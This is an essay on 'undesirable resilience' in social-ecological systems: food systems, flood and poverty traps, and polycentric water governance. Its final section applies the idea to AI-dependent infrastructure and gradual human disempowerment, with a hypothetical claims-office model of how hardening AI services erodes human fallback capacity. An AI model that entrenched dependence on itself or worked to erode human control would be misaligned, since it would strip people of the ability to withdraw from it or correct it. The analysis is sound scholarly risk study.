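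A summary of the paper by TABLE, a platform for debate about food, lists profit as one of several reasons the system persists. The first farmers to try new methods bear the highest costs. Some soils have become so poor that farming them without heavy chemical inputs is no longer profitable, and some areas have lost the species that used to eat the pests. Governments also hesitate to include environmental damage in the price of food, because voters dislike paying more. The firms that profit are therefore not the only ones with an interest in the current system, since higher food prices are hardest on people with low incomes. A reform that protected small farmers and ecosystems could hurt poor families in the cities unless it also compensated them. *Food systems resilience* similarly traces the barriers to resilience to a mismatch between the aims of producers, supply-chain firms, consumers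 and policymakers.

Oliver and colleagues do state their standard, which is that the food system should reliably deliver many of the Sustainable Development Goals for the whole of society. This is much better than an unexplained "undesirable", because a reader can dispute it. But the goals can conflict. More fertiliser may be the quickest way to reduce hunger in a region, but some of it will end up in a lake, and the list of goals doesn't specify how much clean water to give up for more grain.

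### The critique from power

Social scientists have for years criticized resilience research for overlooking such choices. *The power to define resilience in social–hydrological systems* (Dewulf, Karpouzoglou and colleagues, 2019) reviews these criticisms as they apply to rivers, floods and water supply. It quotes two geographers, Cote and Nightingale (2012), who asked "who defines what states/thresholds are desirable, and for whom?" Cretney (2014) raised the same concern in the title *Resilience for Whom?* Fabinyi, Evans and Foale (2014) drew on anthropology and political ecology, and Dewulf and colleagues cite them on who is made worse off when one group becomes more resilient.

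Part of the critique is that the research treats a society as a single unit. A system can be resilient while minorities within it suffer, and measuring the resilience of the whole system will not reveal this. Dewulf and colleagues cite a historical study of the Roman Empire in the sixth century, the Byzantine in the tenth and the Ottoman in the sixteenth. In all three, the state adapted and became more resilient, but elites and ordinary people bore unequal shares of the burden.

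Critics also object that resilience means preserving the existing order. After a disaster, "recovery" often means restoring what was there before, including inequalities of power and gender. This objection is stronger against policy than against the theory, which includes the idea of transformability for systems that should not be preserved. However, the definition of transformability does not specify who decides that a system is unacceptable.

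The remaining criticism is that resilience research ignores power, and therefore the causes of the shocks. A study of how farmers cope with scarce water may take the scarcity as given, even if someone upstream is pumping the river dry. Phil Loring wrote on his blog that resilience is great for a person being punched in the face but does nothing to stop the punching. Some critics add that the idea is convenient for governments, which can hand their responsibilities to markets, communities and families and call the result self-reliance.

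### How far the reply succeeds

Hahn and Nykvist (2017), in *Are adaptations self-organized, autonomous, and harmonious?*, checked the critique against 183 papers on the resilience of social-ecological systems, drawn from 62 journals and published in 2011 and 2012, when the strongest criticism was appearing. They coded a paper's treatment of adaptability as "autonomous" if the system organised itself or if simulated agents followed preset preferences, and as "intentional" if real people planned or organised the change.

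A third of the reviewed papers treated adaptability as an intentional process driven by stakeholders. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Who's got the power?*, a news item about the review, presents this as evidence that resilience research does not ignore power or conflict. It omits the review's finding that 51 per cent of the papers treated adaptability as autonomous.

Hahn and Nykvist's review refutes the claim that the whole field thinks of adaptation as a harmonious process without actors. Some of the papers they reviewed assume conflict and study how people build networks to change who holds power. But critics who claim only a tendency can still cite the review, since just over half the sample fits their description. A paper can also study intention without studying power. It may explain in detail how stakeholders planned a new fishing rule without examining whom they kept out of the meeting.

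Hahn and Nykvist used a word count to estimate how often the field addresses power. Of 798 papers from 2001 to 2015, 44 (5.5 per cent) mentioned "power" in the title, abstract or keywords, and 198 mentioned "transform". The count for "power" could be too low, because a paper about landlords and tenants may never use the word, or too high, because the word also appears in phrases such as "explanatory power" and "power station". Hahn and Nykvist say that the field is increasingly addressing power "at least in absolute terms". That qualification matters because almost any topic will gain papers in a fast-growing field.

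The reply accepts most of what the critics asked for on desirability. Two-thirds of the 183 papers used adaptability in an explicitly or vaguely normative way, and the Stockholm Resilience Centre acknowledges that ideas of what is desirable are often vague. Hahn and Nykvist recommend that researchers either avoid words like "desirable" or tie them to particular actors or a stated framework, such as the Sustainable Development Goals. They suggest defining adaptability as the capacity of actors to change how they manage an ecosystem and so avoid regime shifts that those actors regard as undesirable. This definition makes clear whose judgement is being used, but it does not help when the actors disagree or when the people affected are not among them.

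### Five questions

Dewulf and colleagues reject the critics' more drastic conclusion that resilience is a dead end. They want anyone who uses the word to answer five questions that extend "resilience of what, to what?", and they show how an unexamined answer to each can favour one group.

| Question | An answer that can hide a conflict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience of what? | The survival of the whole system | A study of flood defences leaves out the ecosystems and people around them |
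| At what scale? | One place or one period | Collecting rainwater helps one sub-catchment through a drought but may leave the wider watershed with less |
| To what? | A pressure that the study takes as given | A project helps farmers live with scarce water and ignores extraction upstream |
| For what purpose? | A return to life before the shock | A poor district recovers from a flood and is still poor and still on the floodplain |
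| For whom? | A uniform "community" | Richer households wall out the floodwater and increase the risk to their neighbours |

The last example is a real case from Gorakhpur, a city in northern India, where a resilience project worked with a single slum community in one of the city's 70 wards. Even there, some wealthier households had built boundary walls against the floods, which put neighbours who could not afford walls at greater risk.

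Suppose a flood puts 30 centimetres of water on each of 20 equal plots with one house apiece. Eight households then build walls that keep the water out. If the same volume of water spreads over the other 12 plots, it stands 50 centimetres deep there. The average depth across all 20 plots is still 30 centimetres, so a study that measured only the average would show no effect from the walls.

Whether the walls have made the street more resilient depends on how much flooding counts as unacceptable. If the limit is ankle height, say 10 centimetres, the number of houses with unacceptable flooding falls from 20 to 12, so the street is more resilient. If the limit is knee height, say 45 centimetres, the number rises from 0 to 12, so the street is less resilient. Only the threshold differs between the two counts, and it is part of the answer to "resilience of what".

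People set this threshold differently. In Bangladesh, researchers found that residents disagreed about whether a flood becomes unacceptable when it is ankle-deep or knee-deep. Poorer people, who kept few fixed valuables at ground level, tolerated deeper water than the wealthy did. Dewulf and colleagues warn that officials could use such a finding to justify spending public money on protecting the wealthy.

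Whether resilience is undesirable can also depend on its purpose. The usual aim is to survive disasters, and Dewulf and colleagues favour adding "development resilience", a household's capacity to stay out of poverty over time despite repeated shocks. A family that survives every flood but remains destitute achieves only the usual aim. Development resilience is a sensible goal for an aid programme, but its definition includes a good outcome, so researchers who want to explain why poverty itself lasts will still need the neutral definition.

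### Who gets to answer

Dewulf and colleagues use the political theorist Steven Lukes's account of three forms of power to explain how some people's answers prevail. For example, a landowner's drainage works might make floods worse for the villages downstream. With direct power, he defeats the villagers in an open dispute and the drains stay. With indirect power, he keeps drainage off the agenda, so no dispute occurs. With ideological power, he benefits because the villagers have come to see floods as a normal part of life, perhaps through a programme that taught them to be resilient.

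In the literature that Dewulf and colleagues reviewed, ideological power gets most of the attention, indirect power less, and direct power hardly any. They think this is partly because people rarely fight openly over definitions. An aid worker drafting a project outline, or an official carrying out a wider policy, may decide what "resilience" will mean before anyone else sees the draft. Often nobody defines the term, because everyone assumes its meaning is obvious.

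A drawback of emphasising ideological power is that it is hard to document. Direct power leaves evidence in votes and court rulings, and indirect power in proposals that never reached a meeting, but the main sign of ideological power is an absence of complaint, which can have many other causes. The five questions help because a researcher can use drafts, minutes and interviews to establish who answered each one and when. Dewulf and colleagues propose this kind of research. They doubt that outside experts decide everything, since the terms of international funding may constrain an aid organisation and local elites may steer a consultation to protect their privileges.

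### When people disagree

If a secure supply chain is good for its buyers and bad for the farmers it displaced, perhaps a state can only be undesirable for someone and by some standard. The best argument for this view is that it discourages researchers from presenting preferences as findings, as an ecologist does by writing "undesirable regime" without saying for whom or by what standard. The view also makes disputes easier to conduct, because people who cannot agree on whether a state is undesirable may still agree about who gains and who loses.

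But disagreement alone does not show that nobody is right. Slaveholders opposed abolition, but that does not mean slavery was undesirable only for the enslaved. Dewulf and colleagues allow for this reply when they consider individuals who have rights before the collective grants them any. On that view, a gain to the system cannot make up for a wrong to one of its members. Anyone who holds this view has to defend a moral theory, but so does anyone who simply adds up the gains and losses.

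Some cases can be settled without a moral theory. When the two communities in the shared-lake model fail to cooperate and the water turns murky, both are worse off, so there is no need to ask for whom the result is undesirable, at least between those two. Oxford Martin School's *The Resilient Doughnut* comes close to making the same argument about food. It argues that resistance to change locks in inefficiency and inequality and also erodes the food system's long-term functioning. If so, the people who benefit now should eventually lose as well. The delay weakens the point, because an investor who plans to sell the land in ten years may still do best by resisting reform.

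A writer can call a state undesirable without qualification if everyone affected would be better off out of it, or if it wrongs some people in a way that no benefit to others can make up for. The first claim needs a forecast to support it, and the second needs a moral argument. Most disputes about food or floods meet neither condition. Some people gain and others lose, and listing these gains and losses doesn't determine how to weigh them. Dewulf and colleagues propose a bias towards the poor and marginalised, because these groups repeatedly lack influence over such decisions. This is a reasonable moral principle, but no study of feedbacks could establish it.

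### When people no longer object

Undesirable resilience may be strongest where, unlike in these disputes, nobody complains. The economist Amartya Sen wrote that the worst inequalities survive by "making allies out of the deprived and the exploited", who learn to bear a burden so well that they stop noticing it. Philosophers call such attitudes adapted preferences. Lukes describes a similar process, in which power shapes what people want until they accept their place and have no grievance.

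If people learn to expect little from a bad state, their acceptance of it is poor evidence that it is desirable. They will probably accept it, just as people in a good state would, so an observer cannot tell the two states apart by asking whether anyone objects. Lowered expectations also act as a feedback that helps keep a bad state in place, because they remove the pressure for change that might have ended it. Anyone who judged states by consent alone would therefore rate some of the most deeply entrenched ones most highly.

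One objection to discounting people's preferences as adapted is that somebody has to decide which ones are, and it is easy to reach that conclusion about people who disagree with you. If people who protest are oppressed and people who are content are too oppressed to notice, no observation could count against the theory. Outside experts are already more likely than residents to set the terms of a resilience project, and they would gain still more influence if they could overrule what residents say. People may also understand their own situation. The Bangladeshis who put up with deeper water had less at floor level for it to ruin, which is a good reason to mind a flood less.

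Both sides are partly right, because people can stand by a choice without thinking their options were fair. A family that lives on a floodplain because it cannot afford a dry plot has decided that the floodplain is better than having no home. That decision deserves respect and is a strong reason not to move the family by force. But it does not show whether the family thinks land prices or the drains upstream are fair. Finding out would require asking the family when it knows what causes the floods, can complain without risk, and has a dry plot within reach. If it still prefers to stay, the charge of adapted preferences is much weaker.

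Some harms are also visible without asking people's opinions. The skeletons at Pueblo Grande show anaemia and early death, whatever the Hohokam thought of their canals. Such evidence doesn't settle what outsiders should impose, because people may knowingly give up some health for other things they value. But it is a reason to ask them again, and to look at what they do as well as what they say. After a flood in Villahermosa, Mexico, the authorities tried to keep the riverside free of buildings. Wealthier residents used connections and corruption to get permits anyway. Poorer residents left building materials on the plots, put up shelters, and looked after the pavements and street lights in the hope of gaining a claim to basic services. An official who counted only formal objections could have concluded that these poorer residents accepted the ban.

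## How undesirable resilience is broken, and what that costs

Research on social-ecological systems suggests four ways to end an undesirable state. Reformers can weaken the feedbacks that maintain the state, push the system across the threshold into a different one, use a crisis as an opportunity for change, or build an alternative on a small scale first. Most reforms combine several of these.

### Weakening the feedback or crossing the threshold

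In the lake equation, the size of the change needed to eliminate the murky state depends greatly on which parameter managers change. If the murky lake has b = 0.52 and an input of 0.05, managers who change only the input must cut it by about 60 per cent. If they can instead raise b, the rate at which the lake loses phosphorus, to 0.56, they don't need to cut the input at all. The murky lake loses 0.68 units of phosphorus per unit of time and regains 0.63 from its sediment, so an 8 per cent rise in losses is larger than the entire outside input. Raising b may be more expensive, however.

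To weaken a feedback, reformers have to know which one matters and keep up the pressure until the system has moved. When several feedbacks hold the system in place, weakening one is not enough. In Western Australia, relief for indebted wheat farmers would not have stopped the water table from rising or the terms of trade from falling. *Putting power in perspective* (Lambert-Peck, Echaubard and colleagues, 2024), a review of 40 publications on social-ecological traps, warns that work on a single element may bring short-term relief without addressing the root causes. Stockholm Resilience Centre goes further and holds that piecemeal, incremental change is never enough to leave such a trap. That is too strong, because many small cuts in phosphorus can together clear a lake if people keep making them for long enough.

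A disturbance can move a system out of an undesirable state lastingly only if another stable state exists, the disturbance is strong enough to reach it, and conditions then keep the system there. In some Dutch lakes, managers removed the fish but not the nutrients, so the conditions needed to keep the water clear were missing and it turned murky again.

### When added assets help the poor

*Resilience offers escape from trapped thinking on poverty alleviation* (Lade, Haider and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes three types of aid programme. The first, often used to help poor farmers, provides cash, fertiliser or machinery to push a household over the barrier between poverty and growth. The second lowers the barrier, for example through a savings group or better access to markets. The third is a transformation, which changes how the system itself works, as when farmers combine modern techniques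 with traditional cultivation and decide for themselves how far to depend on world food markets.

They start from a standard model of a savings trap:

dk/dt = s(k)f(k) − (δ + n)k

Here k is physical capital per person, such as tools and machines, and f(k) is what each person produces with it. People save and invest a share s of this output, while wear (δ) and population growth (n) reduce the capital each person has. The share saved rises once capital passes a certain level, because very poor people have to consume almost everything they produce.

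In an invented example of the trap, a household with capital k produces √k and loses 10 per cent of its capital a year to wear and population growth. It saves 5 per cent of its output if k is below 1 and 20 per cent if k is above 1. A poor household settles at k = 0.25 and a better-off one at k = 4. A grant of 0.5 raises the poor household to 0.75, but it slides back. A grant of 1 raises it to 1.25, and it then grows to 4 without further help. Lowering the barrier also works. If access to markets let the poor household save 11 per cent of its output, it would pass k = 1 without a grant.

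The results change when Lade and colleagues add nature to the model. In what they call the intensification trap, poor farmers look after their land and intensive farming degrades it. Suppose that output in the example also depends on soil fertility, and that the new machines and chemicals reduce fertility to 40 per cent of its original level. The better-off state then no longer exists, and if the soil does not recover, the household ends up at k = 0.04, less than a sixth of what it had before the grant. In Lade and colleagues' own model, the push does lead to a richer state, but one so exposed to natural disasters and price swings that a large shock may return the household to its old poverty or, if nature has a tipping point, to something worse. Better market access fails for the same reason.

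The outcome is worse still when the model includes culture. In the Pamir Mountains of Central Asia, farmers have seed varieties that resist drought and pests, grow in poor soil and prevent erosion. These varieties developed together with local farming practices and the local language, and introduced seeds can displace all three. When traditional knowledge helps maintain the land in the model, any push strong enough to cross the barrier leaves very little equipment, nature or knowledge. Losing traditional practices harms the land, which makes the practices harder to keep up.

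Added assets help in the opposite case, which Lade and colleagues call the subsistence trap. Here poverty degrades the land, for example because families have to farm shrinking plots more intensively, and the added inputs don't. In field experiments in Tanzania, conservation tillage (which disturbs the soil as little as possible) combined with extra irrigation restored soil moisture and greatly increased yields. An aid agency should therefore find out who or what is degrading the land before deciding whether to hand out fertiliser.

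These conclusions follow from the models' assumptions, and Lade and colleagues present the models as aids to reasoning, not as predictions. Economists also dispute whether poverty traps with two stable states exist. If a household has only one stable state, no grant can move it out of that state permanently, although lowering the barrier or transforming the system might still help. The modelled transformation, in which farmers keep local crops on part of their land, produces a better-off state with a much wider basin. But the model takes the farmers' decision as given, so it explains why the new arrangement would last but not how farmers come to adopt it. It also covers only a single household or farm, leaving out landlords and governments.

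### Using a crisis

A crisis can weaken several feedbacks at once, because it uses up reserves, discredits the people in charge and makes the old routine impossible for a while. Folke and colleagues describe crises as windows of opportunity in which people recombine experience and knowledge from different sources. The drought that turned Zimbabwean cattle ranches into wildlife conservancies was one such window. The 2008 lobster price crash could have been another, but markets recovered and Maine's fishers went back to the same business.

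A crisis can change a system only if someone has a workable alternative, the authority to start it and enough reserves to survive the transition. A rigid system tends to have few alternatives. Lambert-Peck and colleagues treat a crisis as a juncture that can reinforce the existing path as easily as open a new one. Whoever has a plan ready has the advantage, and that is often the group that already runs the system.

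Nobody knows how often crises lead to reform. Researchers are more likely to study a crisis that changed something than one that didn't, so the published cases probably make waiting for a crisis look like a better strategy than it is.

### Starting small

Reformers who build an alternative on a small scale can start right away and risk less if it fails. According to Lade and colleagues, effective transformations are often intentional and led by people inside the system, even when outsiders support them. These people set priorities based on a different view of the system's purpose, and the change reaches several levels of society.

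A small alternative needs some freedom from the existing rules, money or land of its own, and time. It also needs a way to spread, and many fail at this point. A pilot project may work only because its staff are unusually committed or because it is small. Lade and colleagues give fair trade as an example of transformation, but a premium that supports a few thousand growers might disappear if every grower qualified. The larger system can also force a successful alternative back into the old pattern, as Zimbabwe's autocratic government did.

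### Many centres of decision

Whether anyone can start small depends partly on who has the right to decide. A polycentric system has several overlapping decision-making centres that work partly on their own and partly together. For example, city, state and federal bodies all have a role in an American city's drinking water.

Baehler and Biddle (2019) studied how polycentric systems affect the building and dismantling of poverty and rigidity traps, in a paper that the Ostrom Workshop (2019) listed as *The Promise of Polycentricity in Two U.S. Public Water Systems*. They used process tracing, which follows a case step by step to check whether each link in a proposed chain of causes held. They analysed both cases with a four-phase model of how traps develop and tested eight hypotheses about mechanisms linking polycentricity and traps, six of which the evidence supported. Because the hypotheses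 covered both the influence of polycentricity on traps and the influence of traps on polycentricity, that result does not measure how often polycentric government succeeds. Two cases can show that a mechanism operated, but not how common it is.

They conclude that having many centres supports a system's capacity to adapt only if power is roughly balanced among them and at least one reliably supports both the people who use the resource and the health of the resource.

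The two water systems are probably those of New York City and Flint, Michigan, which *Breaking bad* (Biddle and Baehler, 2019) compares using the same method. Both cities began with the same federal structure. New York's system has been an international model of collaborative management for decades. Flint lost half its population between 1960 and 2015 as car manufacturing declined, and accumulated deficits put the city under emergency management. According to *Constructing Citizenship*, state-appointed officials then changed the city's water supply and failed to treat the new water with anticorrosion agents, which keep lead in old pipes from dissolving. Residents raised well-founded concerns, which officials denied.

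Biddle and Baehler conclude that a formally intact polycentric system can stop working when several conditions combine: regulators enforce rules passively, officials gain more by avoiding blame than by solving the problem, power and wealth are very unequal, and leadership and social ties are weak. Flint also seems to have met neither of the two requirements, since the state's appointees had more power than the city's own institutions and no body with enough power took the residents' side in time. However, New York is much richer than Flint, so comparing only these two cities cannot separate the effect of money from that of how authority was divided.

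The same number of centres can help or hinder reform, depending on whether each can act alone or all must agree. Suppose five bodies decide independently, and each has a 20 per cent chance of trying a reform. If any of them can act alone, the chance that at least one tries is 67 per cent. If all five must consent, and each is 80 per cent likely to agree, the chance that the reform goes ahead is only 33 per cent. These figures depend on the bodies being independent, since five bodies that all defer to the same powerful interest are effectively a single decision-maker.

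The wider literature is just as divided. Baldwin (2023), in *Empirical research on polycentric governance*, finds that polycentric governance is effective in some cases and ineffective in others, and criticises many studies for neglecting the setting in which the centres operate. McGinnis, in *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*, lists six typical failures, including structural inequities, coordination failures and a bias towards small steps, but thinks that even imperfect systems leave people several ways to improve matters. A UC Davis paper sets out rival hypotheses about new decision-making bodies. They may make cooperation harder, or they may stop members of existing bodies from monopolising decisions at the expense of outsiders.

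Lists of favourable conditions also may not reliably predict whether a polycentric arrangement will emerge and survive. *Four Decades of Polycentric Evolution in the Chesapeake Bay Watershed* reports a preliminary finding that conditions in the region made both unlikely, yet collaborative management of the watershed has continued since the 1980s. On present evidence, having many decision-making centres helps people escape a trap when some centres can act without the others' permission and at least one is able and willing to side with those who are badly off. It hinders escape when each centre can veto change or pass the responsibility to another.

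### What disruption costs

Ending a bad state can hurt the people who suffer most under it, as the migrations and violence in the ancient Southwest show. Suppose a new mix of crops yields 30 per cent less than the old one for three years and 20 per cent more after that. A farmer with savings makes up the loss in another four and a half years, but a family that eats everything it grows may not survive the first winter. Even if the reform is excellent on average, it could still ruin this family unless someone pays for its food in the meantime.

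Breaking a regime also does not determine what replaces it. In the intensification trap, the push out of the old regime succeeds but leaves the household worse off. The risk of a worse outcome is greatest where reformers understand why the old state persisted but have no evidence that the intended one would sustain itself.

People can also use talk of a trap or an emergency as a pretext for imposing their own plan. Flint's deficits were real, but the emergency let people whom the residents had not elected make decisions about the water. Giving those who will be harmed by a change a say in when to start and stop it provides some protection, as does proceeding in reversible steps. These safeguards don't justify ignoring the harm that the present state does. People whose health it damages, as at Pueblo Grande, have reason to accept some risk to escape it.

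### Acting early or waiting for evidence

Acting early often requires a much smaller change. With b = 0.52, farmers around a lake on the verge of tipping could keep it clear by cutting their phosphorus by 5 per cent, whereas they would need to cut it by 73 per cent to clear the lake again once it has tipped. But people who act early may be responding to a trap that does not exist, in which case the disruption does harm without any benefit.

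Whether to leave a suspected trap now or wait for more evidence depends on how fast the cost of leaving rises. Suppose leaving now costs $10 million, the chance that the trap is real is 30 per cent, and a few years of observation would show whether it is. People who wait would then leave only if the trap proved real. If leaving later costs $15 million, waiting has an expected cost of $4.5 million and is the better choice. If leaving later costs $100 million, waiting has an expected cost of $30 million and leaving now is better. The two options are equal when leaving later costs about $33 million. Any harm the trap does in the meantime strengthens the case for leaving now.

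This calculation assumes that waiting brings an answer, but observers may recognise a threshold only after the system has crossed it. That favours early measures that would be worth having anyway, such as cutting the nutrients that flow into a lake, but not irreversible ones. For example, a lobster fisher who develops a second source of income gives up much less than one who sells the boat, and still has an income if the lobsters die.

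### What keeps change possible

Societies can prepare for change without knowing which change they will need. In a study of how two American water utilities set their rates, Koebele and Wiechman use "response diversity" to mean the set of options that an organisation's rules provide when service fails unexpectedly. They distinguish this from ambiguity. A manager with three authorised responses to a shortage can act quickly, but one with vague rules may spend the first weeks finding out who is in charge.

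Spare capacity is harder to defend because it looks like waste in ordinary years. *Design for Dynamic Fitness*, by Hornberger, Wiechman and colleagues (2026), observes that urban water systems increasingly operate outside the conditions engineers designed them for, so a reserve based on past droughts may be too small. Institutions can provide some of the reserve. SESYNC's *The Fundamentals* lists functional redundancy, where more than one body can perform the same task, among the features that reduce the risk of failure in polycentric systems.

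Small failures are useful if people permit them and learn from them. *Adaptive Governance in North American Water Systems* describes how managers stabilised rivers for irrigation, flood control and hydropower, which reduced the rivers' ecological resilience and capacity to adapt. A river that sometimes floods its meadows discourages people from building houses there. But the failures have to stay small, and the same families should not bear them every time. There is also little evidence on how well coping with small shocks prepares an organisation for larger changes. *Refining the drinking water resilience gap*, which surveyed 85 community water systems in Connecticut, notes a shortage of empirical work on how water systems respond to either small shocks or larger changes.

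Alternatives also have to stay in use, or people lose the ability to return to them. Someone has to run the old well now and then and teach new staff how it works. The drought-resistant seeds of the Pamirs are little help in a drought if no one remembers how to grow them. To keep that option, farmers have to sow some of them even in years when another variety would yield more.

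## Whether hardening AI-dependent infrastructure could entrench human disempowerment

AI-dependent infrastructure consists of essential services that cannot run at their normal level without AI. Clerks, dispatchers and engineers could lose their skills once AI systems do their work, just as farmers forget how to grow crop varieties they no longer plant. Operators have good reason to harden these services so that they keep running through faults, attacks and outages. But if the services belong to an arrangement in which people have lost influence, hardening them might also make that arrangement more difficult to leave.

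### How people could lose influence

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). It could happen without the misuse or sudden takeover that most accounts of catastrophic AI risk describe, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

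Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly, and give two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also cannot run without human work and thought, so they have to keep enough people fed, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this dependence because they have never seen a society without it. If AI does the work instead, the dependence ends, and deliberate steering also weakens because, for example, a strike has little force against an employer who can manage without the strikers.

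In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy. Firms mostly have to make what people want because people have the money. If AI took over most jobs and nothing replaced the lost wages, firms would turn to other customers.

Governments funded by taxes need productive citizens. Rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar income, need them less and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI profits would be in much the same position. It could also automate its police and army, whose human members can now refuse orders. In culture, ideas have always needed people to carry them, and ideas that ruined those people tended to disappear with them. AI systems that create and spread ideas would remove that limit.

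Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy state may not correct a failing economy, or vice versa, because influence in one system can be used to gain influence in another. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to shape both law and public attitudes. Fixing one system can also move the problem to another. If the government pays an income to everyone who has lost a job, people depend on the government while it no longer depends on their taxes. Competition also discourages firms and states from keeping close human control, since those that do may lose to those that give it up.

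They distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to obtain food, land or energy, from relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever while their share of decisions shrinks towards zero. In the relative case, growing wealth would hide the loss, much as record catches hid the risks of the Maine lobster fishery.

The historical part of this argument is plausible, and rentier states give it some support. The forecast depends on AI becoming a better and cheaper substitute for people in nearly all work. If people kept an advantage in even a few tasks that others badly needed, they would keep some leverage.

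People can also lose influence without losing it permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) breaks the process into steps. People hand important decisions to AI, their ability to shape events erodes, the realistic means of restoring it disappear, and only then is the disempowerment permanent. Delegation alone doesn't make it permanent, because people may keep the right to decide, a replacement for the AI system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Each step needs its own evidence. Hardening matters mainly to the third step, in which people lose the means of restoring their influence.

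### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds the scenarios of gradual disempowerment sociologically thin. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues' paper and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh use only reinforcing feedback, in which each loss of influence leads to the next. Neither gives much weight to stabilising feedback, such as collective action, open conflict and institutions that differ from country to country.

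People act on what they believe AI will do, so a backlash can start long before the technology justifies it. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which these expectations are strong enough to redirect the development of AI. His precedents include the Luddites, who attacked power looms in 1811–12, and the farm labourers who broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, screenwriters in the United States used strikes and collective bargaining to demand rules on AI. Many workers whom AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier generations were. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, China and the European Union, which makes a single worldwide slide into disempowerment less likely.

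Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts and protests, so the charge that they leave out resistance goes a little too far. They ask why people would not notice the danger and coordinate against it, and answer that such resistance loses force as AI replaces people. The disagreement is therefore about timing. Resistance can pull society back if it builds while employers and governments still need people, but it may be too weak if it comes later. Resistance that works only early on would create a threshold, so Jedlička's stabilising feedback could exist and still fail to prevent disempowerment.

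His historical cases can be read the same way. He accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. A writers' strike puts pressure on studios only as long as the studios need writers.

Jedlička also describes a reinforcing feedback in which employees of AI companies, service firms and infrastructure operators could come to depend on AI's continued growth and join its owners in a bloc of "AI-loyalists" that defends it. Such a bloc would resemble the coal interests in the literature on perverse resilience. He does not claim that disempowerment is impossible, and he allows that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted them. His critique is a good reason to doubt a smooth, uniform and worldwide loss of influence, but a weaker reason to doubt that particular services in particular countries could become very hard to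 take back.

### The entrenchment argument

The argument that hardening could close the way back has five premises:

1. AI systems come to run essential services. (Evidence of the direction, but not of the extent.)
2. Hardening makes outages of these services rare. (Well founded if the backups fail independently.)
3. Because outages are rare, fallback capacity decays. Fallback capacity is the people, skills and tools able to do the task without AI. (Conjecture, with a plausible mechanism.)
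4. As fallback capacity decays, exit cost rises. Exit cost is what people lose when they end a dependence on purpose. (True almost by definition.)
5. Withdrawal from AI stays lawful but becomes impractical. (Conjecture.)

The second premise rests on simple arithmetic. If two AI providers are each down for five days a year, at random and independently, both will be down at once for only about 0.07 days a year, or roughly 100 minutes. But Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failures may become correlated if institutions rely on the same models or infrastructure. If a shared data centre causes two of each provider's five days of downtime, adding the second provider cannot reduce outages below two days a year.

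The closest support for the third premise is what Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. When people expect AI to take over a task, firms stop training staff for it and students stop learning it. The shortage of skilled people then makes automation look more necessary. This mechanism is plausible, but Kulveit and colleagues argue for it without measuring it. It also doesn't require hardening, since training can stop while the AI system is still unreliable or before it exists. Hardening may therefore be only a minor cause of any decay in fallback capacity.

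The five premises explain why a bad arrangement could last, but not why it would be bad. A service may be very hard to leave and still be under firm human control. People depend on electricity and clean water, for example, but keep their say over both because they can vote, complain and change the rules. Showing that dependence on an AI service would disempower people requires the gradual disempowerment argument or evidence about that particular service.

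### A claims office

A hypothetical example separates the effects of hardening from those of losing the manual fallback. An insurance office receives 1,000 claims a day, and its AI system normally handles all of them. A trained employee can process 15 a day by hand. When the system is down, the office misses any claims its staff cannot process.

Office A has one AI provider, which is down for five days a year, and 40 trained staff, who can handle 600 claims a day, or 60 per cent of the total. Office B has added a second provider, which reduces outages to 0.1 days a year, but has cut its trained staff to five, who can handle 75 claims a day, or 7.5 per cent. Office C has added a second provider and kept all 40 trained staff. Office D has one provider and five trained staff.

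| Office | AI providers | Trained staff | Claims missed in outages, per year | Claims missed in a deliberate 100-day withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 40 | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| B | 2 | 5 | about 93 | 92,500 |
| C | 2 | 40 | 40 | 40,000 |
| D | 1 | 5 | 4,625 | 92,500 |

Office B is far more reliable than office A from day to day. But if it decided to stop using AI for 100 days, perhaps because the system was treating claimants unfairly, it would miss more than twice as many claims as A would. In this example, the difference depends entirely on the staff, not on having a second provider. Office C has a second provider and would miss as many claims as A, while office D has none and would miss as many as B.

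Hardening still matters because it removes the everyday reason to keep the extra staff. With one provider, the 35 extra employees save 2,625 claims a year during outages, or 75 each. With two providers, they save about 53 a year, or 1.5 each. A manager who judged them only by their work in outages would find them one-fiftieth as useful as before, and would probably let them go. They are now useful mainly because they make a withdrawal feasible. If the office had a 5 per cent chance each year of needing to withdraw, they would again be worth 2,625 claims a year on average. But a manager who does not expect to withdraw will ignore this benefit, and much of it goes to claimants rather than to the office.

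On the same figures, withdrawing the AI could remain lawful but become impractical. Suppose the AI wrongly refuses 3 per cent of claims, or 10,950 a year, and repairing it requires running the office without AI for 100 days. If a missed claim is as bad as a wrongly refused one, the repair takes less than four years at office A to prevent as much harm as it causes, but more than eight at office B. A minister who faces an election every five years might order the withdrawal at office A but tolerate the errors at office B, even though the law and the AI are the same at both.

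Office C may be less secure than the table suggests, because keeping staff on the payroll does not by itself preserve their ability to serve as a fallback. They face a real outage only one day in ten years, so they get almost no practice. If their output fell by 20 per cent a year without practice, after five years they could handle only about 197 claims a day. The office would then miss about 80,300 claims in a 100-day withdrawal, instead of 40,000.

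Office B's position may be better than it looks in the table, because a withdrawal, unlike an outage, allows time to prepare. If B hired and trained 35 people first, it would miss 40,000 claims, just as A would. The additional burden of leaving would be the hiring, the training and the delay. This works as long as someone can still teach the job. Once nobody can, the office has to work out the procedures again, and abandoning the AI takes longer than adopting it did, which is a form of hysteresis.

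Having trained staff also doesn't guarantee that people have influence. On an ordinary day, the AI decides every claim in office C, just as it does in office B. The 40 employees make it feasible to withdraw the AI, but they don't give claimants any say in the rules it applies.

### What is known about dependence

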